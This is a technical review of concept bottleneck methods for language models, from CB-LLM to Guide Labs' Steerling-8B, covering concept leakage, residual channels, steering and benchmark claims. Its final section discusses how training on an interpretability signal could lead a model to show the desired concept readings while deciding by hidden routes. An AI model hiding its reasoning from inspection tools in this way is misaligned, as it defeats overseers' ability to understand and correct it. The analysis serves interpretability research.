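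The concept bottleneck model from Ludan and colleagues reached an average accuracy of 89.6% on three sentiment datasets, compared with 84.0% for GPT-4 without a bottleneck, given up to ten labelled examples, and 90.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. On six other datasets, which included patents, news topics and fake news, the bottleneck model averaged 74.5%, GPT-4 76.5% and the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 82.3%. The largest gap was on fake news, where the bottleneck model reached 75.5% and the fine-tuned model 95.0%. Ludan and colleagues suspect that some concepts in that dataset depend on one another. For example, whether a claim is true can depend on when someone made it, but a linear predictor adds up the scores for the two concepts without accounting for that dependence.

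GPT-4's concept scores were also less reliable on fake news. For the median concept, its answer matched that of crowdworkers 55% of the time, compared with 89% for restaurant reviews. In a separate check on six datasets, three of the paper's authors judged that 25% of the concepts repeated others and that 15% "leaked", meaning that the concept was the task itself under another name. This differs from concept leakage as defined earlier. For example, a value for "is this review favourable?" may carry no information beyond what its name describes and still not help explain a sentiment prediction.

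Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, used the large model only for training. Their method, C3M, adds a concept layer to a smaller language model such as BERT or RoBERTa. It starts with a few concepts that people have labelled, such as acting and storyline for film reviews. ChatGPT generates others, such as soundtrack, and labels each text as positive, negative or unknown on each concept. Some of these labels are wrong, so the method trains on blends of two examples, made by averaging their internal representations, concept labels and correct outputs.

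RoBERTa without a bottleneck predicted the ratings of restaurant reviews with 73.1% accuracy. A bottleneck trained directly on the enlarged label set reached 69.9%, and blending raised that to 72.9%. Tan and colleagues found that joint training gave the best accuracy on both concepts and ratings, and they credit it with concept values "better aligned with the task labels". In the image models, joint training also produced the most leakage. Tan and colleagues did not measure leakage in the text models, but correcting concept values improved those models' accuracy, so any leakage did not make them unresponsive to an expert.

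Both methods need a separate answer for every pair of text and concept, and Text Bottleneck Models need new answers for every text they classify. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) count the queries needed to label DBpedia, a collection of short encyclopedia entries in 14 classes. Its 560,000 training texts and 476 concepts require 266,560,000 queries. Labelling 1,000 of these texts with an open 8-billion-parameter model took 8.75 hours. At that rate, the full training set would take about 200 days.

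One later answer to this cost is to label far fewer concepts. BC-LLM, which Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) describe in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, keeps a list of about five concepts and revises it over about five rounds. At each step it drops one concept, shows a language model part of the data, typically half, and asks for a replacement. It then labels the data for the new concept and accepts it with probability

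$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\; \frac{p(\text{held-out labels} \mid \text{list with the new concept})}{p(\text{held-out labels} \mid \text{list with the old concept})}\right),$$

where both probabilities also take account of the labels the language model has seen. A concept that predicts the held-out half better always gets in, and a slightly worse one sometimes does, which keeps the search from getting stuck. A language model that saw no data would propose many irrelevant concepts, and one that saw all of it would leave nothing to check its proposals against. Feng and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under some technical conditions, the search settles on the most predictive concepts even if the language model's suggestions are poor.

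Feng and colleagues' method labels tens of concepts, whereas earlier methods labelled hundreds or thousands, because the number grows with the length of the concept list times the number of rounds. They report better accuracy than other interpretable methods and, in some settings, than black-box models. They prefer yes-or-no answers because graded answers leak extra information.

### CB-LLM for classification

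Sun and colleagues kept the long list of concepts but removed the queries for scoring them. Their method, CB-LLM, prompts ChatGPT once per class for common features of texts in that class, so every concept belongs to one class. A sentence-embedding model, which gives texts of similar meaning similar vectors, then converts each concept and each text into a vector. The score of concept $c_i$ for text $x$ is the dot product of their vectors. Scoring all of DBpedia took about 1.7 hours.

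The next step, Automatic Concept Correction, uses the class labels to change these scores. CB-LLM then trains a language model and a concept layer together to reproduce the corrected scores, using the same similarity measure as Label-free CBM. Finally, it replaces negative concept values with zero and fits a sparse linear output predictor.

The table shows accuracy with RoBERTa as the language model. SST2 consists of sentences from film reviews, and AG News consists of news articles in four topics. For the row "labels from a language model", Sun and colleagues adapted the two 2023 methods and labelled only 1,000 texts per dataset.

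| Model | SST2 | Yelp reviews | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without correction | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| CB-LLM with correction | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Labels from a language model | 92.7% | 95.3% | 89.7% | 98.4% |
| Black-box model | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |

With correction, CB-LLM is never more than 0.6 points below the black-box model, and it beats that model on two datasets. Sun and colleagues write that CB-LLM significantly outperforms the language-model labels even without correction, but in this table the uncorrected version beats them only on AG News, by less than half a point. The claim holds for their second set of results, which use GPT-2 as the language model. With RoBERTa, CB-LLM's advantage over the earlier approach comes almost entirely from the correction.

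Crowdworkers rated, from 1 to 5, how well the texts that most activated a concept matched its name. CB-LLM with correction averaged 4.12, and the adapted 2023 methods averaged 2.75. They tied at 3.47 on SST2 and differed most on DBpedia, where CB-LLM scored 4.13 and the adapted methods 2.13. In a second task, workers compared explanations of single predictions and preferred CB-LLM's in half the comparisons.

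### What the correction puts into the concepts

Let $S_i(x)$ be the score of concept $i$ for text $x$, let $y$ be the text's true class, and let $M(c_i)$ be the class for which ChatGPT proposed the concept. The corrected score is

$$S_i^{\text{corrected}}(x) = \begin{cases} S_i(x) & \text{if } S_i(x) > 0 \text{ and } M(c_i) = y, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A concept gets a target of zero if it belongs to a different class from the text's label, whatever the text says. For example, ChatGPT proposed "overpriced" for negative reviews and "amazing flavours" for positive ones. If two hypothetical reviews both praise the lobster and complain about the price, the one labelled positive gets a target of zero for "overpriced", and the one labelled negative gets a target of zero for "amazing flavours".

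| Review | "Overpriced", before | "Amazing flavours", before | "Overpriced", after | "Amazing flavours", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled positive | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Labelled negative | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

Before correction, the scores are correct for both reviews but do not distinguish them. After correction, each review has one false target, and the position of the zero reveals the class. The unit named "overpriced" learns from targets that mean "overpriced, in a negative review". Its name does not include the review's class, so that extra information is concept leakage as defined in the previous section.

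The test accuracies are valid because CB-LLM has no access to the test labels, but they do not show that the named concepts are enough to classify the texts. In sequential training, the concept predictor normally learns without the class labels. The correction reintroduces them through the concept targets, and because the language model itself trains on these targets, it learns the classification task much as the black-box model does. The project page for *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* describes the step as "ensuring concept-class alignment".

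The human ratings would not reveal this either, because if a unit responded to every sports article, its top texts would still fit the name "sports events and achievements". One of the five top texts for that concept reports the death of a baseball player.

The concept values do retain information beyond the class, since the correction preserves differences between concepts of the same class. Two concepts for world news, "terrorism and security threats" and "human rights violations and advocacy", have clearly different top texts. Sun and colleagues also switched off "overpriced" in the Yelp model, which changed its predictions for 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of these reviews clearly called the place overpriced. This is reasonable evidence that the unit responds to price, though it would be stronger if compared with the share of all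 negative reviews that complain about price. In one of the 2,726 reviews, "amazing flavours" was active despite the negative label, so the trained units do not follow the corrected targets exactly.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly by checking whether predictions get worse when true concept values replace the predicted ones, as in the crow and raven example. Sun and colleagues switched a concept off, which does not test this. The 2026 paper also treats concept values that separate by class as a sign of leakage, and the correction trains CB-LLM's values to separate this way.

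The closest thing to a published critique of CB-LLM is in a paper proposing a competing method, *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025). It measures how well CB-LLM detects its concepts using the F1 score, which penalises both missed concepts and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. On DBpedia with BERT, CB-LLM classified 99.3% of texts correctly but scored only 56.0 on concepts. With the larger DeBERTa, it classified 99.4% correctly and scored 42.1 on concepts. On medical abstracts, its concept scores were below 30.

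These numbers probably make CB-LLM look worse than it is. Its values are graded, and Bhan and colleagues converted them to yes or no before comparing them with labels from another language model. Their own model, CT-CBM, was trained on labels of that kind and scored 92.9 on DBpedia with BERT. With a less resource-intensive labelling method, it had less of an advantage, and its concept score on AG News fell from 74.5 to 52.1. Even so, the conversion alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points between task accuracy and concept detection. Bhan and colleagues do not discuss the correction step.

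CT-CBM also tests whether a concept list is long enough. It trains one version with only named concepts and another with an added unlabelled path, and keeps adding concepts until the version with only named concepts performs nearly as well as the other. It then discards the unlabelled path. On five datasets, 12 to 19 concepts were enough. Newer work still uses CB-LLM as a baseline, as *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) does on AG News.

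### Why text generation needs an unlabelled channel

A text generator cannot discard the unlabelled path as easily as a classifier can. A topic classifier chooses among a handful of classes, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 entries. If the model's only concepts were the four AG News topics, it would have to make the same prediction after "the" as after "scored" whenever the concept values were the same. No practical list of named concepts covers all the grammar, spelling and facts needed to choose the next word, so the model also needs unlabelled units to represent what the list leaves out.

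These units may also encode the named concepts, which would weaken interventions, as the second path did in the post-hoc image models.

The problem first arose in generative image models. In *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) place a concept layer in the middle of a generator, with one part for named concepts and another for everything else. They train the model with the generator's usual loss, a concept loss and an orthogonality loss, which pushes the dot product of the two parts towards zero. Ismail and Adebayo founded Guide Labs, the company behind Steerling-8B.

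*Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* applies the design to generative adversarial networks, variational autoencoders and diffusion models. In a 2023 workshop version, Ismail and colleagues report that steering through the concept layer beat several baselines on real-world data for all three. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025), from the group behind CB-LLM, criticises existing methods for requiring expensive training from scratch.

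Orthogonality is also a weak form of separation. If a concept has strength $s$, the vectors $(s, 0)$ and $(0, s)$ are orthogonal for every $s$, but either one is enough to recover $s$ exactly.

### CB-LLM for generation

For text, Sun and colleagues try to remove the concept from the unlabelled channel with adversarial training. Their generator passes the hidden state of Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to a layer of concept units and a parallel layer of unlabelled units. A linear output predictor reads both and computes the logits for the next token. During training, a linear classifier tries to identify the text's concept from the unlabelled units alone, while those units learn to defeat it. The total loss is

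$$L = L_c + L_t + L_e + L_d + \lambda R(W).$$

| Term | What lowers it |
|---|---|
| Concept loss, $L_c$ | The concept units identify the text's concept |
| Token loss, $L_t$ | The model gives the correct next token a high probability |
| Negative entropy loss, $L_e$ | The classifier gives every concept the same probability |
| Detection loss, $L_d$ | The classifier identifies the concept |
| Sparsity penalty, $\lambda R(W)$ | The weights from concepts to tokens are few and small |

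The detection loss trains the classifier, and the negative entropy loss, $L_e$, trains the unlabelled units to make the classifier less certain of the topic. With four topics, $L_e$ is 0 when the classifier is certain and falls to about −1.39 when it gives each topic a probability of 25%. Sun and colleagues discard the classifier after training.

To test steering, they set one concept to 100 and the others to 0, had the model generate 100 tokens without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to check whether the text belonged to the chosen class. They also measured the text's perplexity under the original Llama 3, which is lower when that model assigns the text a higher probability.

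| Dataset (number of concepts) | Steering success, adversarial | Steering success, without | Perplexity, adversarial | Perplexity, without | Perplexity, black-box model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (2) | 82% | 57% | 116.22 | 59.19 | 84.70 |
| Yelp reviews (2) | 95% | 69% | 13.03 | 12.39 | 6.62 |
| AG News (4) | 85% | 52% | 18.25 | 17.93 | 12.52 |
| DBpedia (14) | 76% | 21% | 37.59 | 35.13 | 41.50 |

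Adversarial training greatly improves steering, especially on DBpedia, where success rises from 21% to 76%. Sun and colleagues describe the results without it as close to random, which is fair for SST2. But 21% on DBpedia is about three times the chance rate of 7%, so the concept units had some effect there even without adversarial training.

On Yelp reviews, the bottleneck model's text has about twice the perplexity of the black-box model's. Sun and colleagues reply that small differences do not affect quality, because text that is not fluent can reach a perplexity of around 500. This is a good argument that the model still writes sentences, but the doubling means that Llama 3 gives the bottleneck model's tokens, on average, about half the probability it gives the black-box model's. Almost all of the increase on Yelp occurs even without adversarial training, so that training is not the main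 cause. It may be on SST2, where adding it nearly doubles perplexity. Across three base models and four datasets, the bottleneck raised perplexity in ten of twelve comparisons. These measures do not test whether the model can still reason or answer questions as well as before.

The base model is large, but the bottleneck also had few named concepts. These were only the datasets' class labels: two sentiments, four news topics or 14 kinds of encyclopedia entry. Everything else about the text had to pass through the unlabelled units. In a further experiment, a chatbot had four concepts, two for detecting harmless and harmful requests and two for producing harmless and harmful replies. It detected harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy and followed interventions 91% of the time. Anyone who controls the concept values can steer it towards harmful replies as well as harmless ones.

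### What a linear classifier can miss

The classifier in CB-LLM is linear, so its failure to find a concept in the unlabelled units does not prove that the concept is absent. In an invented example, two unlabelled units $u_1$ and $u_2$ each take the value +1 or −1. They are equal in sports texts and opposite in business texts, and all four combinations are equally common. The output predictor computes logits of $3(u_1+u_2)$ for "goal", $-3(u_1+u_2)$ for "match", $3(u_1-u_2)$ for "shares" and $-3(u_1-u_2)$ for "profit".

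| Text | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | "goal" | "match" | "shares" | "profit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | +1 | +1 | 6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Sport | −1 | −1 | −6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Business | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| Business | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 |

Each unit is +1 equally often in both kinds of text, so neither helps a linear classifier. The classifier minimizes the detection loss by giving both topics 50% every time, which also minimizes the negative entropy loss. Yet the units together determine the topic, and the output predictor uses this information. When the model turns these logits into probabilities, sports words get more than 99% in sports texts and business words get more than 99% in business texts, without any contribution from the concept units. The output predictor can do this despite being linear because the conversion from logits to probabilities is nonlinear.

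Training may never produce a code like this, and the steering results suggest that the adversarial classifier removes much of what would otherwise compete with the concept units. But those results come from setting a concept to 100. They show that a value this large can override whatever remains in the unlabelled units, but they do not measure how much the model relies on those units to carry the concept in ordinary use. Freezing the finished model and training new, non-linear classifiers on its unlabelled units would be a stronger check, but Sun and colleagues do not report one.

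## The concept bottleneck in Guide Labs' Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, in February 2026. The model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens of text and learned 33,732 named concepts while it was learning language, whereas CB-LLM added at most 14 concepts to an existing language model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report that Guide Labs published in June 2026, describes Steerling-8B's design and tests.

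Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model trained to fill in hidden tokens. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens, which it can fill in any order. The concept bottleneck does not require a diffusion model, and Guide Labs also tried it on models that predict one token after another.

### Labelling the training text

To build the list of concepts, Guide Labs had the language model Mistral Small write short tags for 44 million passages. Guide Labs then grouped the 14 million distinct tags by meaning, dropped incoherent groups, had Mistral name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. Most of the concepts are topics, and about 130 describe tone, references to groups of people or safety-related content. A smaller model learned to assign the concepts and then labelled all 11 billion passages of the training text.

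The smaller model's labels are less reliable than the ones it was trained on. Mistral rated how clearly each concept was present in its passage, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). Concepts assigned through the original tags averaged 3.50, and those assigned by the smaller model averaged 2.94.

Guide Labs also tested the names with eight annotators, who saw the words that occur unusually often in a concept's passages and rated how well several candidate names fitted them. Over 34 concepts, the library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less. In an earlier round with 100 concepts, annotators reported a clear concept in 55% of their responses and incoherence or noise in 17%. These ratings concern the labelled text, not Steerling-8B, so they cannot show whether a value inside the model represents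 the concept it is named after.

### The concept module

At each position in the text, the network computes a hidden state $h$ of 4,096 numbers. One small network reads $h$ and gives each named concept $i$ a value $k_i$ between 0 and 1. Another does the same for 101,196 unlabelled concepts, with values $u_j$. Every concept also has a vector that the model learns in training, $K_i$ or $U_j$. The module multiplies each vector by its value and adds up the results:

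$$\hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}.$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is the named part, $\hat{u}$ is the unlabelled part, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual left over from the other two. The finished model uses only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unlabelled ones at each position.

The output predictor is linear. If $W_y$ is its weight vector for token $y$, the logit of that token is

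$$\ell_y = \hat{k} \cdot W_y + \hat{u} \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y.$$

The first two terms split further into one contribution per concept, so a person can see how much the concept "tenant-landlord legal relations" added to the logit of "deposit".

Training combines four losses:

- The language modelling loss rewards the model for giving the hidden tokens a high probability.
- The concept loss compares the named values with the labels. A label applies to a whole passage and does not mark where the concept occurs, so the model first computes the probability that the concept appears at least once, $1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{i,t})$, over all tokens $t$ in the passage.
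- The reconstruction loss trains the unlabelled part to match what remains of $h$ after subtracting a named part computed from the true labels.
- The independence loss penalises covariance between the named and unlabelled parts. Like the linear classifier in CB-LLM, it can miss information that the two parts share in a non-linear way.

Guide Labs argues that the linear measure is appropriate because the parts are added together and then pass through a linear output predictor. This is a good argument about logits but not about probabilities, as the example of sports and business texts showed.

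The language modelling loss can also cause concept leakage. Independent training would guard against this, but the model would then never be trained on its own estimates. Guide Labs compromises by phasing out the true labels. The named part always comes from them at the start of training, and half the time by the middle of the main training run. That share falls to zero in mid-training, a final stage of 150 billion tokens.

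A test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model supports holding the share at one half during the main run. Lowering it to zero left accuracy unchanged, but the match between the concepts' names and the tokens their vectors promote scored only about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 at one half. But mid-training removes this protection, and the report's four interpretability measures don't test for extra information in the concept values afterwards.

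### Why an exact sum proves little

Guide Labs distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness in concept-based explanations. Causal faithfulness requires that the concept's value is used to compute the output, that its stated contribution predicts the effect of changing it, and that the change is of a kind that occurred in training. Semantic faithfulness requires that the concept's description matches what the value encodes, and that the concepts together account for enough of the prediction. Leakage is a failure of semantic faithfulness. For example, if the value for "sports" also encodes gender, its stated contribution to a logit can be exactly correct even though its name omits gender.

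This distinction matters because of the residual. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier design without one, in which the output predictor received only $\hat{k} + \hat{u}$. The design in the June report keeps the residual because removing it made the model worse. In the 1.5-billion-parameter test, accuracy on HellaSwag, a benchmark for choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, levelled off at about 0.31 without the residual and 0.36 with it.

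That seems to conflict with the December post, which reports that models with and without the concept module had almost the same accuracy. One possible reason is that the vectors of the unlabelled concepts in the June tests all lie in a space of only 256 dimensions. This saves memory but leaves more of the hidden state to the residual, and the December post does not mention such a limit.

When the model keeps the residual, the three parts add up to the hidden state, whichever concepts are chosen. In an invented example, the hidden state is $(2, 1)$ and the output weights for the token "goal" are $(3, 1)$, so the logit is 7. The one named concept, "football", has a value of 0.9.

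| Vector for "football" | Named part | Unlabelled part | Residual | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, 0)$, suited to the concept | 5.4 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 7.0 |
| $(-1, 2)$, picked at random | −0.9 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| $(-1, 2)$, with a larger unlabelled part | −0.9 | 7.4 | 0.5 | 7.0 |

The sum is always exact because the residual is defined as the difference. Renaming the concept "gardening" would not change any of the numbers. Even with a random vector, the effect of an edit can be predicted correctly from the contribution. Setting the value to 0 while holding the other two parts fixed raises the logit from 7.0 to 7.9, as a contribution of −0.9 implies. If the model recomputed the residual after the edit, the logit would return to 7.0.

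It also follows that, without edits, Steerling-8B makes the same predictions it would make if the output predictor read the hidden state directly. Guide Labs' published code adds the residual in ordinary use too. Training encourages the model to carry some information in the concepts by setting random parts of the residual to zero, at a rate of 10% in the main run and 30% in mid-training. But in use, the module splits the hidden state into parts, and information can reach the output predictor without passing through the named concepts.

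### How much the named concepts carry

Guide Labs' answer is to measure how large the residual's share is. For each prediction, it computes

$$\frac{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}$$

and averages the result over held-out text. The finished model scores 0.876, so the residual accounts for about an eighth of the total.

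In the football example, this measure correctly gives the suitable vector a higher score (84%) than the random one (16%). But it gives 94% for the random vector with a larger unlabelled part, because it pools named and unlabelled concepts. The reconstruction loss trains the unlabelled part to fill in whatever the named part leaves out, so a high pooled share is likely whether or not the named concepts contribute much. None of the report's four interpretability measures gives the named share separately, so a score of 0.876 could include 0.80 from named concepts or 0.10.

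Guide Labs' February announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is better evidence than the share because it directly measures the effect on the model's answers. However, the test left the unlabelled part in place, so it did not test the named concepts alone.

Some of the unlabelled concepts are readable. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists the tokens that each one promotes most and finds concepts for British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. On a coherence score computed from the model's own vectors, most unlabelled concepts fell between 0.20 and 0.30 and most labelled ones between 0.35 and 0.45, but a language model rated the two groups about equally crisp. A person or a language model has to guess a name for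 each unlabelled concept from its list of tokens, with no label to check the guess against.

There is better evidence that the named concepts have roughly the right meaning. Their values separate passages that contain a concept from passages that don't with an AUC of 96.2%, which is the chance that a passage with the concept gets a higher value than one without it. Mistral also rated how well each name matched the tokens that the concept's vector promotes most, and the average was 3.73 out of 5 at the end of the main run. This score is more convincing because no loss had yet trained the vectors to match their names. But Mistral had also written the names, and a vector that promotes football words may promote other things too.

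The separation between the named and unlabelled parts got worse late in training. The independence loss stayed near zero for the first two thirds of the main run, then rose to about 2.7. Guide Labs attributes the rise to its training schedules, which by then hid more tokens and supplied fewer true labels. It inferred this from the timing, and its smaller tests had not shown the problem. During mid-training, Guide Labs added a penalty on overlap between the residual and the named part, and the independence loss fell from 1.907 to 1.546, still well above its early level.

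### Cost and scale

A module for 33,732 concepts makes up about 89% of the parameters when the rest of the model has 10 million, but only about 4% in Steerling-8B.

To measure how much the module reduces quality, Guide Labs trained models with and without it and compared their losses. It says the comparison covers three orders of magnitude of compute and concludes that the module raises the loss by a small amount that stays fixed as scale increases. But the runs without the module used between $6 \times 10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, a 17-fold range, and those with it used between $10^{19}$ and $3.09 \times 10^{20}$, a 31-fold range. The two ranges overlap only from $10^{19}$ to $10^{20}$. The claim of three orders of magnitude makes sense only if it includes Steerling-8B, at $7.6 \times 10^{22}$, and the comparison has no 8-billion-parameter model without the module.

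The module's performance penalty did not appear to grow within the tested range. Loss fell slightly faster with compute in models that had the module. The exponents with and without it were −0.070 and −0.060 for ordinary models, and −0.072 and −0.053 for diffusion models. Guide Labs attributes the difference to the smallest models, which the concept list overburdens. That is plausible, but it also makes these runs a poor basis for estimating a fixed penalty at 8 billion parameters.

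A curve fitted to the small runs predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well across a nearly 250-fold increase in compute. The predicted loss was 2.61 and the actual loss was 2.72, which means the model gave the correct tokens roughly 10% less probability than forecast. The forecast applies only to models with the module, so it does not show what loss a model without the module would have reached.

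The remaining evidence on how much the bottleneck reduces performance is a comparison of Steerling-8B with other developers' models from 2023 to 2025. The last column below is calculated from the reported scores, excluding GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Training compute, relative | Average, seven benchmarks | GSM8K | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
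| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |

Guide Labs writes that Steerling-8B is ahead of models trained on comparable budgets. It beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K, where its score rose from 14.0 to 44.4 after mid-training on extra mathematics. LLaDA, which is also a diffusion model and used about twice the compute, is ten points ahead. These models differ in training data as well as design, so the gap could be larger or smaller than any drop in performance caused by the concept module. Still, the table shows that a model with a concept module can perform as well as ordinary open models from 2023.

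### Steering

To steer Steerling-8B towards a concept, Guide Labs adds the concept's vector to the hidden state at several earlier layers instead of raising the concept's value in the module. The exact sum does not predict how the rest of the network responds to the added vector. A steering test therefore measures whether the vector pushes the text in the right direction, but provides little evidence about whether the listed contributions are meaningful.

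For each of 72 concepts, Mistral scored the generated text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and on how well it read. The harmonic mean of the two scores is high only if both are high.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Before mid-training, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
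| Before mid-training, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Before mid-training, steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but the text was much worse. About a third of the concepts did not become active in the module at any steering strength. Guide Labs explains that training had never included an added concept vector, so the model had not learned to respond to one.

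Mid-training therefore included four short practice phases. These added a concept's vector at tokens that express the concept, and rewarded the model for activating it and for making words typical of that concept more likely. In a shorter trial of mid-training, the harmonic mean was 1.088 without the practice phases and 1.189 with them. Most of the gain was in text quality.

The final score of 1.148 nearly matches the score for prompting, but the prompting score comes from the earlier model. Mid-training raised the model's average on seven benchmarks from 32.1% to 42.4%, so it probably improved the response to prompts too. An earlier test in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) used 100 other concepts and 2,000 samples and found a harmonic mean of 0.997. The average concept score in that test was 0.783. On the June report's rubric, a 1 means the concept is present but weak.

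### The objection to training on an interpretability signal

After the February release, simulus objected in *simulus shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the concept loss is "an obvious example of The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the output of the tool that people use to inspect it. The model may learn to produce the desired readings from the tool while making its decisions some other way. Steerling-8B could then look interpretable, simulus argues, even though the listed concepts have no causal effect on what it does.

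Taken literally, the objection fails, because each concept value is a term in the sum, so changing it while the other parts stay fixed changes the logits. But the random "football" vector also has a causal effect in this sense. A more serious objection is that the named concepts could track the labels closely while the unlabelled part and the residual determine the output. The pooled share and the test without the residual, both already in the announcement, do not rule this out for the unlabelled part. The module also does not explain how the 32 layers before it produce the hidden state. Guide Labs acknowledges this limit and does not claim that people can understand the whole model.

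Outsiders can examine the question because the weights are public, although Guide Labs released code for running the model but not for training it. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes a developer loading the model on a desktop machine, generating text without trouble and trying out the steering controls. This confirms that the release works but does not test the concepts. In June, Guide Labs also opened Clarity, a platform built on Steerling-8B, to invited users.

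The objection is weaker against the current training than it would be against some alternatives. The concept loss rewards the model for recognising what a passage is about and does not penalise any particular concept for being active when the label is correct, so it does little to encourage the model to hide one. But in the June report's conclusion, Guide Labs suggests that later training could reward a model for which concepts it uses to reach a decision, as well as for what it writes. A model trained that way could earn the reward by moving a penalised concept into the unlabelled part.
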